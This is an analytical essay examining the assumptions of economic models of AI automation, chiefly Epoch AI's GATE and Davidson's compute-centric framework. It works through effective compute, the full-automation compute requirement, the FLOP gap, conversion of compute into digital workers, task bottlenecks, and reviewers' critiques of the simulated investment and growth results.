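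When growth rates are constant, the distinction therefore affects the level of C more than its long-run growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) can reasonably multiply the growth in hardware investment, hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency into a single rate for effective compute, which it conservatively puts at about tenfold a year. The law of motion is most useful when investment changes abruptly. If all purchases stopped, hardware research would add nothing to C, but S would still grow at 70% a year at first, which would more than offset depreciation of 30%.

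Some improvements fit neither category. If a new training method needs a number format that only new chips support, its benefit is partly embodied. New software can also make old chips faster by using capacity that the hardware had from the start.

In another equation, *GATE* adds the effective compute that the planner devotes to training each year to the size of the largest training run, as if developers kept training a single model forever. Epoch AI argues that this matters little while training budgets grow quickly, because the latest additions make up most of the total. If yearly training compute grows fivefold, the latest year accounts for 80% of the sum. If it grows by only 20% a year, the latest year accounts for 17%, and most of the "largest run" is compute that developers actually used for earlier models. The simplification is therefore least accurate in scenarios where investment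 levels off.

### Where the default values come from

The appendix to *GATE* explains each default. Some are based on measurements of the quantity itself, others on measurements of something related, and several on judgement alone.

| Quantity | Default | Basis | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting H | 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar | Speed and price of an H100 | Measured |
| Spending on compute | $200 billion a year | Spending by major AI firms in 2024, about $50 billion a quarter | Measured, but broader than chips |
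| Hardware research | $100 billion a year | Budgets of five companies, extrapolated to 100 firms | Partly measured |
| Software research | $5 billion a year | 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each | Judged from a 2019 count of authors |
| λ for both laws | 0.14 | 0.4 from work on the chess program Stockfish, times 0.35 | Measured elsewhere, then adjusted by judgement |
| β for hardware | 0.077 | Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | Estimated from data |
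| β for software | 0.32 | Progress in computer vision, chess and other fields | Estimated from data |
| Depreciation | 30% a year | Chip failures in Titan | Measured on one machine |
| Adjustment timescale | 2 years | 635 chip-factory projects, 1990–2020 | Measured for factories |
| Adjustment exponent | 4 | Assumed steeper than for ordinary capital | Judged |
| Ceiling on H | 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar | Limits of silicon chips and a future electricity price | Calculated from judged inputs |
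| Ceiling on S | 10^4 | Continuation of the past trend | Judged |
| Limit on usable compute | 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year | Chip efficiency and 1% of the Earth's heat output | Calculated from judged inputs |

Some of this evidence is thin, including the figure for hardware research. The five companies together spent about $37 billion in 2022. Epoch AI assumed that a company's research budget is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth-largest spends a tenth as much as the largest. It then added up the budgets of 100 companies to get $90 billion, which it rounded to $100 billion.

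The $5 billion for software covers only salaries. It leaves out the compute for experiments and the cost of data, although Anthropic alone reportedly spent $4.1 billion on compute for development in 2025. This omission affects the starting level, and if those other inputs produced part of the past growth in S, attributing that growth to salaries also makes the model overestimate the effect of hiring more researchers.

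The appendix also has several internal inconsistencies, three of which concern software. The ceiling on S is 10^4 in the table but 10^5 in the text, λ for software is 0.0625 in the table but 0.14 in the text, and the text gives the software research budget as both $5 billion and $10 billion. Only a λ of 0.14 and a budget of $5 billion reproduce the published value of θ for software, so of these three, only the ceiling remains ambiguous.

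Epoch AI tells users to read the results as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions. It considers the model most useful for the general pattern of AI automation and the numbers much less reliable. The search for the planner's best choices can fail for some combinations of parameters, so Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the parameters slightly and check whether the result persists.

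### Hardware and software as complements

Growiec (2019), in *The Hardware-Software Model*, divides the inputs to production along different lines, and Growiec and two colleagues developed the idea in their 2024 paper. Production requires physical action and instructions for it. Hardware is whatever performs the action, including human muscle, machines and computers. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, including human thought as well as computer programs. People and machines can replace each other within each group, but the elasticity of substitution between the groups is below one. In words, the framework is:

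- output = F(hardware, software)
- hardware = human physical labour + physical capital, including compute
- software = human cognitive work + digital software
- digital software = technological knowledge × algorithmic skill × compute.

The last line closely resembles C = Q × S, so better algorithms multiply the value of compute in both approaches. But Growiec and colleagues also count compute as hardware, along with the machines and buildings that production needs, and in their model no amount of software can replace hardware. If hardware stays fixed while software improves without limit, output approaches a maximum. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, that maximum is twice the starting output if the elasticity is 0.5, and 16 times if it is 0.8.

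Within effective compute, by contrast, a tenfold gain in algorithms exactly offsets a tenfold shortage of chips, up to the ceiling on S. *GATE* does have bottlenecks later on, because tasks that AI cannot do hold back output. But it combines human or AI labour with ordinary capital at an elasticity of substitution of one, so abundant AI can always compensate for a lack of machines. A model that merges chips and algorithms in this way cannot represent an economy with excellent software but too little equipment to act on it. In the hardware–software framework, this is the normal outcome once AI can do all cognitive work, because hardware, and compute in particular, becomes the scarce input and sets the pace of growth.

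The two approaches also differ on limits and on what counts as progress. Growiec and colleagues argue that thermodynamics limits machine efficiency and that algorithmic skill at any given task has a maximum, but that the number of useful ideas has no limit. *GATE* caps all software efficiency. Growiec and colleagues also count a faster machine as more capital and use "technical progress" only for better instructions. Their framework therefore has no separate variable for hardware efficiency, so a user cannot study the effect of more chip research.

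The main argument for merging Q and S is that researchers can roughly estimate Q from chip sales and S from training runs. To measure hardware and software in the American economy from 1968 to 2019, Growiec and colleagues had to divide every kind of equipment between the two. They assumed that equipment contains more software if the people who use it do more mental work, an assumption they call tentative. By this measure, the stock of digital software grew by 4.8% a year and physical capital by 2.8%. Yet a study they cite found that general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year from the 1980s. Their software series measures the dollar value of past investment, not the product of knowledge, skill and compute that the theory describes. The data also end before the recent surge in AI investment. They offer little help in estimating the elasticity between hardware and software in an economy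 where AI does much of the work, and the framework's predictions depend on that elasticity.

### Data and the single dimension

*GATE* has no input for data. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make its automation dates too early if data become scarce while compute remains plentiful, especially for tasks that require physical experiments. If better data account for much of past algorithmic progress, as Millidge argues, the model also includes their benefits in S but leaves out their cost. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* does include data. It gives compute a weight of 0.35 and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between data and compute. In a standard production function with these values and constant returns to scale, a hundredfold increase in compute alone would raise output only about 3.3-fold. These values are modelling choices, so the result only illustrates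 how much omitting data could matter.

Epoch AI lists as another limitation that its model treats algorithmic progress as one-dimensional. Some improvements reduce the compute needed for tasks AI can already do, while others make new tasks possible, and the model represents both as an increase in S. Epoch AI considered the relationship between them too poorly understood to model separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has since modeled the two separately for AI research, with one variable for output per unit of compute and another for the share of tasks AI can perform. In that model, progress in one cannot replace progress in the other.

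A single index also ignores the order in which operations must happen. Each training step depends on the previous one, and chips need time to exchange results between steps. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) finding that these delays could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, however many chips a developer owns. Even at the upper limit of 10^31 FLOP, and with S at its ceiling of 10^4, a training run would amount to 10^35 effective FLOP, about 30 times less than the 10^36.5 that *GATE* assumes AI needs to perform every task in the economy. Under *GATE*'s defaults, extra computation at inference could close that gap, but not the larger gap left by a limit of 10^28 FLOP.

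## Assumptions that turn effective compute into labour

Economic models convert effective compute into labour in two steps. The effective compute used to train the best AI system determines which tasks AI can do (the extensive margin). The effective compute available for running AI, divided by the amount one digital worker needs, determines how many digital workers do those tasks (the intensive margin). Direct evidence for either step is scarce, and the main constants are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

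### Training compute and the share of tasks

*GATE* adapted the first step from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson assumes that, with the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of experimentation, some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI that does every cognitive task as well as a human professional. This amount is the full-automation requirement, C*. In his framework, better algorithms only reduce the number of physical operations needed to reach C*. The framework leaves out the possibility that full automation needs a new approach to AI and not just better and larger versions of current methods.

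Davidson's best guess for C* is 10^36 FLOP. He guesses that 10^32 would be enough for AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, so his FLOP gap is 4. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to software and working practices within a year if they made it a priority. The percentages therefore measure what AI could do, whether or not firms have adopted it. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does in a physical job, such as processing what a plumber sees.

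*GATE* turns these two numbers into a complete function. Let C be effective training compute, g the FLOP gap and f₀ the share of tasks that computers can already do, which is 10% by default. Below C*/10^g, the share stays at f₀. Between that threshold and C*, it is

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log₁₀ C − log₁₀(C*/10^g)] / g,

and above C* it is 100%. Every tenfold increase in compute between the two points therefore automates the same additional share of tasks.

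Suppose C* is 10^32 FLOP and the gap is 4 orders of magnitude. The share starts to rise at 10^28 FLOP, and each tenfold increase then adds 22.5 percentage points, so each doubling adds about 7.

| Effective training compute | Share of tasks with a gap of 4 | Share of tasks with a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 10% | 10% |
| 10^29 | 32.5% | 10% |
| 10^30 | 55% | 10% |
| 10^31 | 77.5% | 55% |
| 10^32 | 100% | 100% |

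If C* is held fixed, a wider gap means that partial automation starts earlier and proceeds more gradually. The economy barely changes until shortly before AI can do everything if the gap is narrow.

The time between partial and full automation is the width of the gap divided by the yearly growth in effective compute of the largest training run, both measured in powers of ten. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would raise effective training compute by about half a power of ten a year, so a gap of four powers of ten would take eight years. Recent growth has been faster. If training compute keeps rising fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency, S, rises 2.7-fold, as the 2024 estimate from released models suggests, the same gap would take three and a half years.

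*GATE* uses a straight line between the two points for convenience, but it can accept any other function. With an optional setting, the planner considers several possible functions that are identical up to some level of automation, after which all but one flatten out. Early data would therefore reveal little about which function is true. In the example, a function that stopped for good at 55% would match the true one exactly until a developer trained a model with more than 10^30 effective FLOP. The true function still always reaches 100%, so the model never simulates a world in which automation stalls. Davidson considers the opposite risk, and gives a probability of about 6% to a sudden jump of more than ten years of AI progress around the human level.

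### The size of the FLOP gap

Davidson based his gap of 4 on several weak pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | A run of 10^27 effective FLOP would probably not be enough for 20% of tasks, and C* is 10^36 | Below 9 |
| Language models | GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
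| Brain size | If a brain that is 10% larger adds 5 IQ points, one ten times larger adds about 120, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute | About 2 |
| Length of training problems | The hardest tasks may require training on problems that last a month, and the easier ones only on problems that last ten seconds | Above 5 |
| Partial automation | Firms find it hard to automate part of a job, so even partial automation may require nearly full capability | Smaller |

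Davidson concluded that anything from about 1 to 8 was possible. The argument from brain size is especially doubtful because it extrapolates from small differences between people to a tenfold difference. He also points out that it ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. AI that is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others could automate part of the economy long before the rest, which implies a wider gap.

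*GATE* has a wider default gap, about 5.9, for which Epoch AI also claims only weak evidence. Epoch AI expected substantial automation within about a decade and assumed that the largest training run would grow by five powers of ten in that time, to about 10^30.5. With C* at 10^36.5, that leaves a gap of about 6. But physical training compute has recently grown by seven powers of ten per decade, not counting gains in algorithms. At that pace, the largest run would pass 10^30.5 in about seven years, so the assumed amount of compute no longer matches the expected date of automation.

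The two models also start with different shares of tasks already automated. Davidson put the share below 1%, because estimates of the whole AI market were only $10 billion to $100 billion a year. *GATE*'s 10% also includes earlier automation by computers. Epoch AI chose it partly because spending on computing had reached about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which corresponds to a share of 10% in its production function. A user who combines Davidson's gap with *GATE*'s starting share measures the gap from a different point than Davidson did.

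### Brain computation and the value of C*

No developer has come near full automation, so estimates of C* come mostly from biology. According to *GATE*, Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person who learns a profession by the age of 30 has used about 10^24 FLOP. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" study used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much training compute a transformative AI system would need. Epoch AI takes its default of 10^36.5 FLOP and a range of 10^33 to 10^41 from her study.

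The lifetime figure and the default differ by a factor of about 10^12. Part of the difference comes from how long a model must work on each training example before getting feedback. If a model runs at the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second and needs 10^13 examples, training uses about 10^29 FLOP when each example takes ten seconds and about 3 × 10^34 when each takes a month. Nobody knows which tasks need long examples, or whether a model could learn them from many short ones.

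One successful forecast supports the general method. According to *GATE*, Hans Moravec calculated in 1976 that the visual part of the human brain had 1.6 million times as much processing power as the machines then used for computer vision. With computing power doubling every two years, computers would close that gap in about 40 years, and machine vision did become competitive with people around then. Still, the brain's speed is weak evidence of how efficiently an artificial network learns. The largest training runs have exceeded 10^24 FLOP several hundredfold without producing AI that can do everything a 30-year-old can.

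Davidson made two changes to Cotra's distribution. He raised the requirement tenfold because doing every cognitive task is more demanding than transforming the economy. He also cut the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. Since many people considered his median of 10^36 too high, he ran his model again with a median of about 10^31. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median time from 20% to full automation fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. Both dates account for AI's own contribution to research, which speeds up the later stages.

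Units cause a further problem. Davidson states C* in FLOP of 2020 quality, as does Cotra's study in his account of it. *GATE* sets S to 1 at the start of 2025 but uses Cotra's number without a conversion. How much this matters depends on how fast algorithms improved in between:

| Growth in S per year, 2020 to 2025 | C* in 2025 FLOP, if it was 10^36.5 in 2020 FLOP | Grok 4's training run in 2020 FLOP |
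|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (doubling every 2.5 years) | 10^35.9 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 2.7× | 10^34.3 | 7 × 10^28 |
| 10× | 10^31.5 | 5 × 10^31 |

The first row uses the cautious rate that Davidson took from Cotra, and the others use estimates from released models. Grok 4 had half of the 10^32 FLOP that Davidson thought sufficient for 20% of cognitive tasks in the last row, but only one 50,000th of that amount in the first. This comparison favours the high rates, which mostly measure how fast followers catch up and may not apply to the best models. Even so, with the same C*, AI in 2025 could be close to large-scale automation or far from it, depending on a growth rate that researchers have not established.

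Cotra's and Davidson's estimates cover cognitive work or a general transformation of the economy. *GATE* applies its C* to every task, including physical ones, although a comparison with the brain's computation does not show that training a large enough network will enable robots to lay bricks.

### From chips to digital workers

Once AI can do a task, the number of digital workers doing it is

N = inference compute assigned to the task / compute needed per worker.

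A fleet of one million H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, can perform 10^21 FLOP per second. If a digital worker needs as much compute as Carlsmith estimates for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, the fleet could run one million workers. Davidson assumed that a worker would need 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, which reduces the number to 100,000. In practice, chips run below their peak speed, which lowers the number of workers, while better algorithms raise it by reducing the compute each worker needs.

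| Need per worker, in FLOP per second | Workers at peak speed | Workers at 30% of peak speed | Workers at 30% of peak speed, if S is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10 million | 3 million | 30 million |
| 10^15 | 1 million | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 10^16 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The number of workers that chips can replace also depends on working hours. A person who works 2,000 hours a year is at work 23% of the time. If the compute needed per worker is for each second of actual work, chips that run day and night replace 4.4 times as many people as the table shows.

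In *GATE*, the effective compute needed per worker rises with the difficulty of the task. The model orders all tasks from the easiest, numbered 0, to the hardest, numbered 1, and task i requires at least 10^(15 + 9i) effective FLOP per year. The value for the easiest task comes from early software for reading printed characters, which used about a million operations per character. At 20 characters a second, that is about 6 × 10^14 FLOP per year, which Epoch AI rounded up to 10^15. For the hardest task, Epoch AI started with Carlsmith's estimate of 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year and raised it to 10^24 because the brain is very efficient.

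With S at 1, a single H100 at peak speed can therefore do the work of 30 million workers on the easiest task and about 950 on a task in the middle, while matching one worker on the hardest task takes 33 chips. Two data points, character recognition and the brain, determine the scale. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction, both at the lower end and in the rise from the easiest task to the hardest.

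Training and inference use the same kind of chips, so C* also affects how many digital workers could run when full automation arrives. A training run of 10^36 FLOP that lasts 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, requires hardware performing 10^29 FLOP per second. If each worker needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the same hardware could then run 10^13, or 10 trillion, workers. Davidson gets the same number from his own assumptions. A C* of 10^31 would give 100 million workers, and a C* of 10^28 would give 100,000. A high C* therefore delays full automation but makes digital labour extremely abundant when it comes. In Davidson's simulations, a shortage of inference compute rarely delays automation, but that result depends partly on his high C*. He acknowledges that if C* were below 10^28, there might be too few AI workers to speed up research much.

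The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objects to the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. He argues that it accumulates algorithms and specialised equipment, while the "workers" are copies of a program that the owner switches on and off as needed. *GATE* calls the term a metaphor, and keeps it for simplicity and because AI would become a perfect substitute for human labour at full automation. The choice of term doesn't change the arithmetic, since N depends on this year's compute and not on last year's workers. But the term can mislead, because an owner can move all the copies from translation to bookkeeping in a day, which no employer can do with people.

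### Trading training for inference

A developer can also get better results from a model by letting it compute for longer. The model can write out intermediate steps, or it can produce many answers and the developer can pick the best. Davidson cites an experiment in which OpenAI had a model generate 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and then chose among them. This improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

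*GATE* represents this trade with the formula

capability = effective training compute × (extra inference)^(1/m),

where m is the number of powers of ten of inference that replace one power of ten of training. In its example, the largest run is 10^30 FLOP, the model can use up to 100 times as much inference compute as normal, and m is 2. The result is 10^30 × 100^(1/2) = 10^31, so the model can do the same tasks as one trained with ten times as much compute. By default, the maximum is 100,000 times the normal inference compute, which is worth a factor of about 316 in training.

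The extra computation makes each digital worker more expensive. If a task requires more training compute than the largest run provides, the model multiplies the need per worker by

(required training compute / actual training compute)^m.

In the earlier example, with a C* of 10^32 and a gap of 4, a run of 10^30 FLOP would let AI do 55% of tasks without extra inference and 77.5% with up to 100 times as much inference. By *GATE*'s scale, the million H100s could do the work of about 340 million workers on the hardest task that needs no extra inference, but only 32,000 on the hardest task AI can do with it. The second task's greater difficulty accounts for a factor of about 100 in this difference, and the extra inference needed to make up for missing training accounts for another factor of 100.

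A larger training run is the better choice if it saves more compute than it adds. Extending the run to 10^31 FLOP takes another 9 × 10^30 FLOP and saves about 9 × 10^23 FLOP per worker per year on the hardest task in the extended range. The savings therefore match the extra training compute after about 10 million worker-years on such tasks. A task that employs millions of people could justify the larger run on its own, but one that employs a few thousand would not.

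The evidence for m comes mainly from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI. According to *GATE*, the review found that a 10- to 100-fold increase in inference compute can replace about a 10-fold increase in training compute. Most single techniques work over a range of one or two powers of ten, and combinations work over a few more. The value of m has a large effect on estimated output. Davidson imagines a training run 100 times smaller than C* requires, with enough inference compute for 100 billion fully capable workers. He supposes that the resulting AI workers would produce as much as 1 billion fully capable ones, which corresponds to an m of 1. With *GATE*'s m of 2, the equivalent would be only 10 million.

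A single m for all tasks is also hard to defend. Generating 100 answers helps when someone can easily tell which one is right, as with a computer program that can be tested. It helps much less with a business strategy, where the result may take years to appear. For tasks like that, training a better model may be the only way to improve the results.

Golub also questions the assumption in *GATE* that more training never makes a task more expensive to run and often makes it cheaper, since the largest models usually cost the most per token. A larger model may need fewer tokens, or its price may include part of the training cost, but he asks for an explicit account of how this works. The defence of this assumption is that a developer can spend extra training compute to make a smaller model perform as well as a larger one, and the owner could then run the smaller model for simple tasks. This is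 reasonable for tasks many people need, but less so for rare tasks, where nobody may find it worthwhile to train a cheaper model.

### One efficiency factor for two uses

Both steps multiply physical compute by the same S. If S doubles, the best model moves up the scale of tasks and every installed chip runs twice as many AI workers. The argument for using the same S is that the limited measurements available show similar rates of progress for training and for running a model of fixed capability. Many inventions also help with both. For example, a network that needs fewer operations per token takes less compute to train and to run.

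Some inventions improve efficiency in only training or only running AI models, such as a method that lets existing models run on less compute. Suppose that training efficiency grows threefold a year and running efficiency only twofold. After five years, training efficiency has risen 243-fold and running efficiency 32-fold. An economic model that used the training figure for both would overstate the number of digital workers by a factor of 7.6.

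The single factor also has an odd consequence when S reaches its default ceiling of 10,000. The hardest task then needs 10^20 physical FLOP per year instead of 10^24, which is about 3 × 10^12 per second. That is 300 times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, so one H100 could replace 300 people at the most demanding work in the economy. Epoch AI set the initial requirement above the brain's level because it considered the brain very efficient, yet its default ceiling lets software become far more efficient than the brain.

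### Copies and single workers

Within each task, *GATE* adds the number of digital workers to the number of human workers. This is partly a matter of definition, since a digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much of the task as one person. If one copy can answer 40 customer emails an hour, 1,000 copies can answer 40,000. The addition is sound for work that consists of separate jobs like these, as much work does.

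It is less suitable for a single large project. If a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence and 100 workers share the rest, they finish only 4.8 times as fast as one worker, and no number of workers can be more than five times as fast. A hundred projects side by side would still produce a hundred times the output, but none would finish sooner. Davidson's model allows for this in research by including a penalty for adding more researchers at once. Of the parameters he tested, only C* and the FLOP gap had a larger effect than this penalty on how quickly partial automation becomes full automation.

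The addition also leaves out differences in quality. *GATE* treats work that requires a better worker as a separate, harder task. Once a model has enough training for a task, further training doesn't improve its work on that task or reduce the inference it needs. A program that diagnoses illnesses far more accurately than any doctor would count as no more than an ordinary doctor, unless the modeller made more accurate diagnosis a separate task.

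Golub points out that the relationship between people and AI will probably change as AI improves. AI that handles routine work can make an experienced specialist more valuable, but more capable AI might later supervise or replace them. *GATE* treats AI as a perfect substitute for people within a task and keeps the strength of bottlenecks between tasks constant.

### Time delays and physical work

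Dividing total compute by the compute each worker needs assumes that operations are interchangeable, no matter where and when they happen. For inference, this is roughly true across separate conversations, which can run on separate machines. Within a conversation, a language model produces its tokens one after another, so ten times as many chips do not make one answer arrive ten times sooner. A task with a deadline, such as steering a car, needs fast enough local computation. Spare capacity in a distant data centre does not help if the signal takes too long to get there.

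Physical work is a larger gap in the formula. The compute for a digital bricklayer may be cheap, but the bricklayer also needs a robot body, which the formula for N leaves out. Davidson avoids part of this problem by counting only cognitive tasks and assigning a fixed share of work to machines and equipment. *GATE* puts physical and mental tasks on the same scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI has advanced more slowly in the physical world and that digital workers there may need a different production function. It left these differences out because there is no good data on the value of physical tasks or on robot technology.

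Both models also assume that firms start using AI as soon as it can do a task. Davidson expects delays to be short in AI research and chip production, which do not depend on public acceptance, and longer elsewhere. In his personal forecast, he lengthened the transition by about 30% as a rough allowance for such delays and other frictions.

### A single order of tasks

The automation function ranks all tasks by the compute they require, and more compute always makes the next task possible. Language models have shown a similar pattern. Davidson reports that, on extrapolated trends, models would solve some benchmarks with about one ten-thousandth of the training compute that others need, which suggests that tasks differ in how much they require. A single ranking also keeps the calculation manageable, because the modeller can describe all of AI's abilities with one number.

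In *GATE*, a task's position on the line determines both its training requirement and its inference requirement, so the model has to treat each task as demanding in both respects or in neither. Real tasks can require a lot of one and little of the other. Recognising a rare disease in a scan may take a great deal of training but little inference, while checking thousands of pages of contracts for a missing clause may take modest training but a lot of inference.

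Data and economic incentives also affect the order in which AI automates tasks. If data for a task are scarce, raising C may not be enough for AI to do it, so two tasks with the same position on the line may become automatable many years apart. Developers also put more effort into automating tasks that employ many well-paid people. In *GATE*, such incentives can change when AI takes over a task, but not the order in which it takes over tasks.

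Finally, both models keep the list of tasks fixed. Golub points out that AI could expand some kinds of human work, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. If new tasks for people keep appearing, reaching C* for the tasks of 2020 or 2025 would not automate the whole economy. If AI can learn each new task as soon as it appears, fixing the list makes little difference. A comparison with the brain cannot settle which will happen, because it concerns whether AI can do a job, not whether customers would prefer a person to do it.

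## From digital workers to economic output

The next step after estimating how many digital workers can do each task is to calculate how much they add to output. They may add very little. For example, if AI could design any number of buildings but only people could build them, extra designs would soon be worth almost nothing. Growth models represent such bottlenecks with a formula that combines all tasks into a single quantity of labour.

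### Combining tasks

Let T_i be the number of people and digital workers on task i. In *GATE*, the composite labour input is

X = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is the same at every level of production. If ρ is −1, σ is 0.5. Any negative ρ gives an elasticity below one, so the tasks with the least labour limit total output.

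Suppose that L people start out spread evenly over all tasks, so that X = L. AI then supplies unlimited labour for a share f of the tasks. As T_i grows without limit, T_i^ρ falls to zero because ρ is negative, and these tasks drop out of the sum. Only the remaining share, 1 − f, still matters. If people cannot change tasks, each remaining task keeps its original labour, and

X = [(1 − f) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ).

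If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of them has L/(1 − f) people, and

X = [(1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1).

These are the highest values X can reach, however many chips the economy builds. The table gives them for a ρ of −1 and for *GATE*'s default of −0.65.

| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | ρ = −1, people move | ρ = −1, people stay | ρ = −0.65, people move | ρ = −0.65, people stay |
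|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0L | 1.4L | 2.5L | 1.7L |
| 50% | 4L | 2L | 5.8L | 2.9L |
| 90% | 100L | 10L | 350L | 35L |
| 99% | 10,000L | 100L | 120,000L | 1,200L |

The economy gets close to the ceiling with a fairly modest supply of AI. If ρ is −1, AI can do half of all tasks, and people move to the other half, then N digital workers give X = 4LN/(L + N). With as many digital workers as people, X is 2L, and with nine times as many it is 3.6L. A tenfold increase from there would raise X by only about 10%. For X to rise much further, AI has to learn new tasks.

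The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. Epoch AI based its default on studies that estimate the elasticity of substitution for the whole economy at between 0.45 and 0.87. With half of all tasks automated and people free to move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling is 3.5L at the lower elasticity and 207L at the higher one. The studies measure how easily capital replaces labour, not how easily one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the two elasticities differ when firms can change which tasks they automate.

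### Adding capital

Labour needs buildings and machines. With *GATE*'s default values, output is

Y = A × X^0.65 × K^0.35,

where K is ordinary capital and A is a productivity factor that stays constant. Users can add a fixed input such as land, but by default the model has none.

If half of all tasks have unlimited AI labour, ρ is −1 and people move, X rises fourfold. With capital fixed, output then rises by a factor of 4^0.65, or 2.5. If people stay where they are, X only doubles and output rises by a factor of 1.6. For output to rise fourfold, capital must also rise fourfold.

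Epoch AI's documentation has a similar example in which ρ is −0.5 and a third of tasks receive infinite labour. It says output would rise by a factor of 2.25, but that is the rise in X if nobody changes tasks. With capital held fixed and given its default weight, output would rise by a factor of 1.7.

### The simulations

When it announced *GATE* in March 2025, Epoch AI reported that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. In the simulations, growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the historical average of 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the economy could build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

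That June, two of the model's developers, Potlogea and Ho (2025), discussed the results in more detail in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They found that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, requires automating 50% to 70%. They had expected bottlenecks to slow growth more than they did. In their simulations, even a much more negative ρ usually did not prevent a large acceleration.

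The formula for the ceiling helps to explain this result. Bottlenecks limit the level of output, but output can grow quickly while the ceiling is rising. If people move freely, the ceiling on X grows at a rate of

(1 − 1/ρ) × (yearly rise in f) / (1 − f).

With *GATE*'s defaults, each tenfold increase in effective training compute automates another 15% of tasks. If training compute grows tenfold a year and AI has reached 30% of tasks, the ceiling on X rises by 54% a year, and output by 35% even with capital fixed. If automation advanced by only 3 percentage points a year, output would grow by 7% a year. If digital workers are plentiful as soon as AI can do a task, as this calculation assumes, explosive growth depends on the speed of automation at least as much as on ρ.

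The full-automation requirement (C*) and the FLOP gap together determine this speed. Epoch AI names them, along with the returns to hardware and software research, as the most influential parameters. It promises a sensitivity analysis in its documentation but gives no results there for different values of C*. The table gives a rough estimate of the effect of changing C*, assuming that effective training compute grows tenfold a year. The simulation starts with a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which extra inference can make equivalent to a run of 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. *GATE* sets the FLOP gap at 55% of the distance, in powers of ten, between the starting run and C*, so a user who changes C* also changes the gap.

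| C* | Level at which automation starts to rise | Years to reach that level | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10^30.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 4.4 | 12.8 |

The planner would change its investment in each case, so the simulated dates differ from these. But even at a fixed pace, the date of full automation varies by eight years across Epoch AI's range for C*.

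Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default results far too aggressive, and call its prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To temper the results, they turned on three optional settings together. One makes research spending less effective, another prevents people from changing tasks, and the third makes investors uncertain, with a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. With these settings, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

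That last result deserves less weight than the others. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the model probably makes poor predictions near and after full automation. All three settings also only delay full automation, which the simulation always reaches. Yet an economy in which some tasks were never automated could also grow quickly for a long time. If people kept 3% of tasks forever, the default ρ would allow X to rise about 220-fold even if nobody switched tasks.

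### The $25 trillion puzzle

The simulated planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Buyers actually spent $196 billion on AI chips that year. Potlogea and Ho attribute the planner's choice to the value of automating labor, since the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation is worth that much annually, achieving it six months sooner would roughly repay a $25 trillion investment, before discounting for the delay.

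Reducing the effectiveness of research spending hardly changes the initial investment. Adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15% of world output, which is still far above anything observed. Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations for the gap, such as expected regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' reluctance to act on unfamiliar risks. They conclude that the world may be investing too little, though they weigh this against the possible harms of AI.

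This discrepancy is also evidence against the model. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that investors with a lot of money at stake may know about obstacles that *GATE* leaves out. One such obstacle could be the cost of robots for physical work. Epoch AI itself calls the immediate jump in AI spending unrealistic.

### The reviews and the reply

In one of two extensive reviews that Epoch AI commissioned before the release, Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of bottlenecks but warned that many of the main predictions could be fragile if ρ changes over time or differs widely between parts of the economy. He also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, which can have large effects on timing because investment builds on itself. He questioned the premise that companies do too little AI research. They ignore some of its benefits to others, but they also ignore risks such as political instability,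 and firms racing for a monopoly may invest too much.

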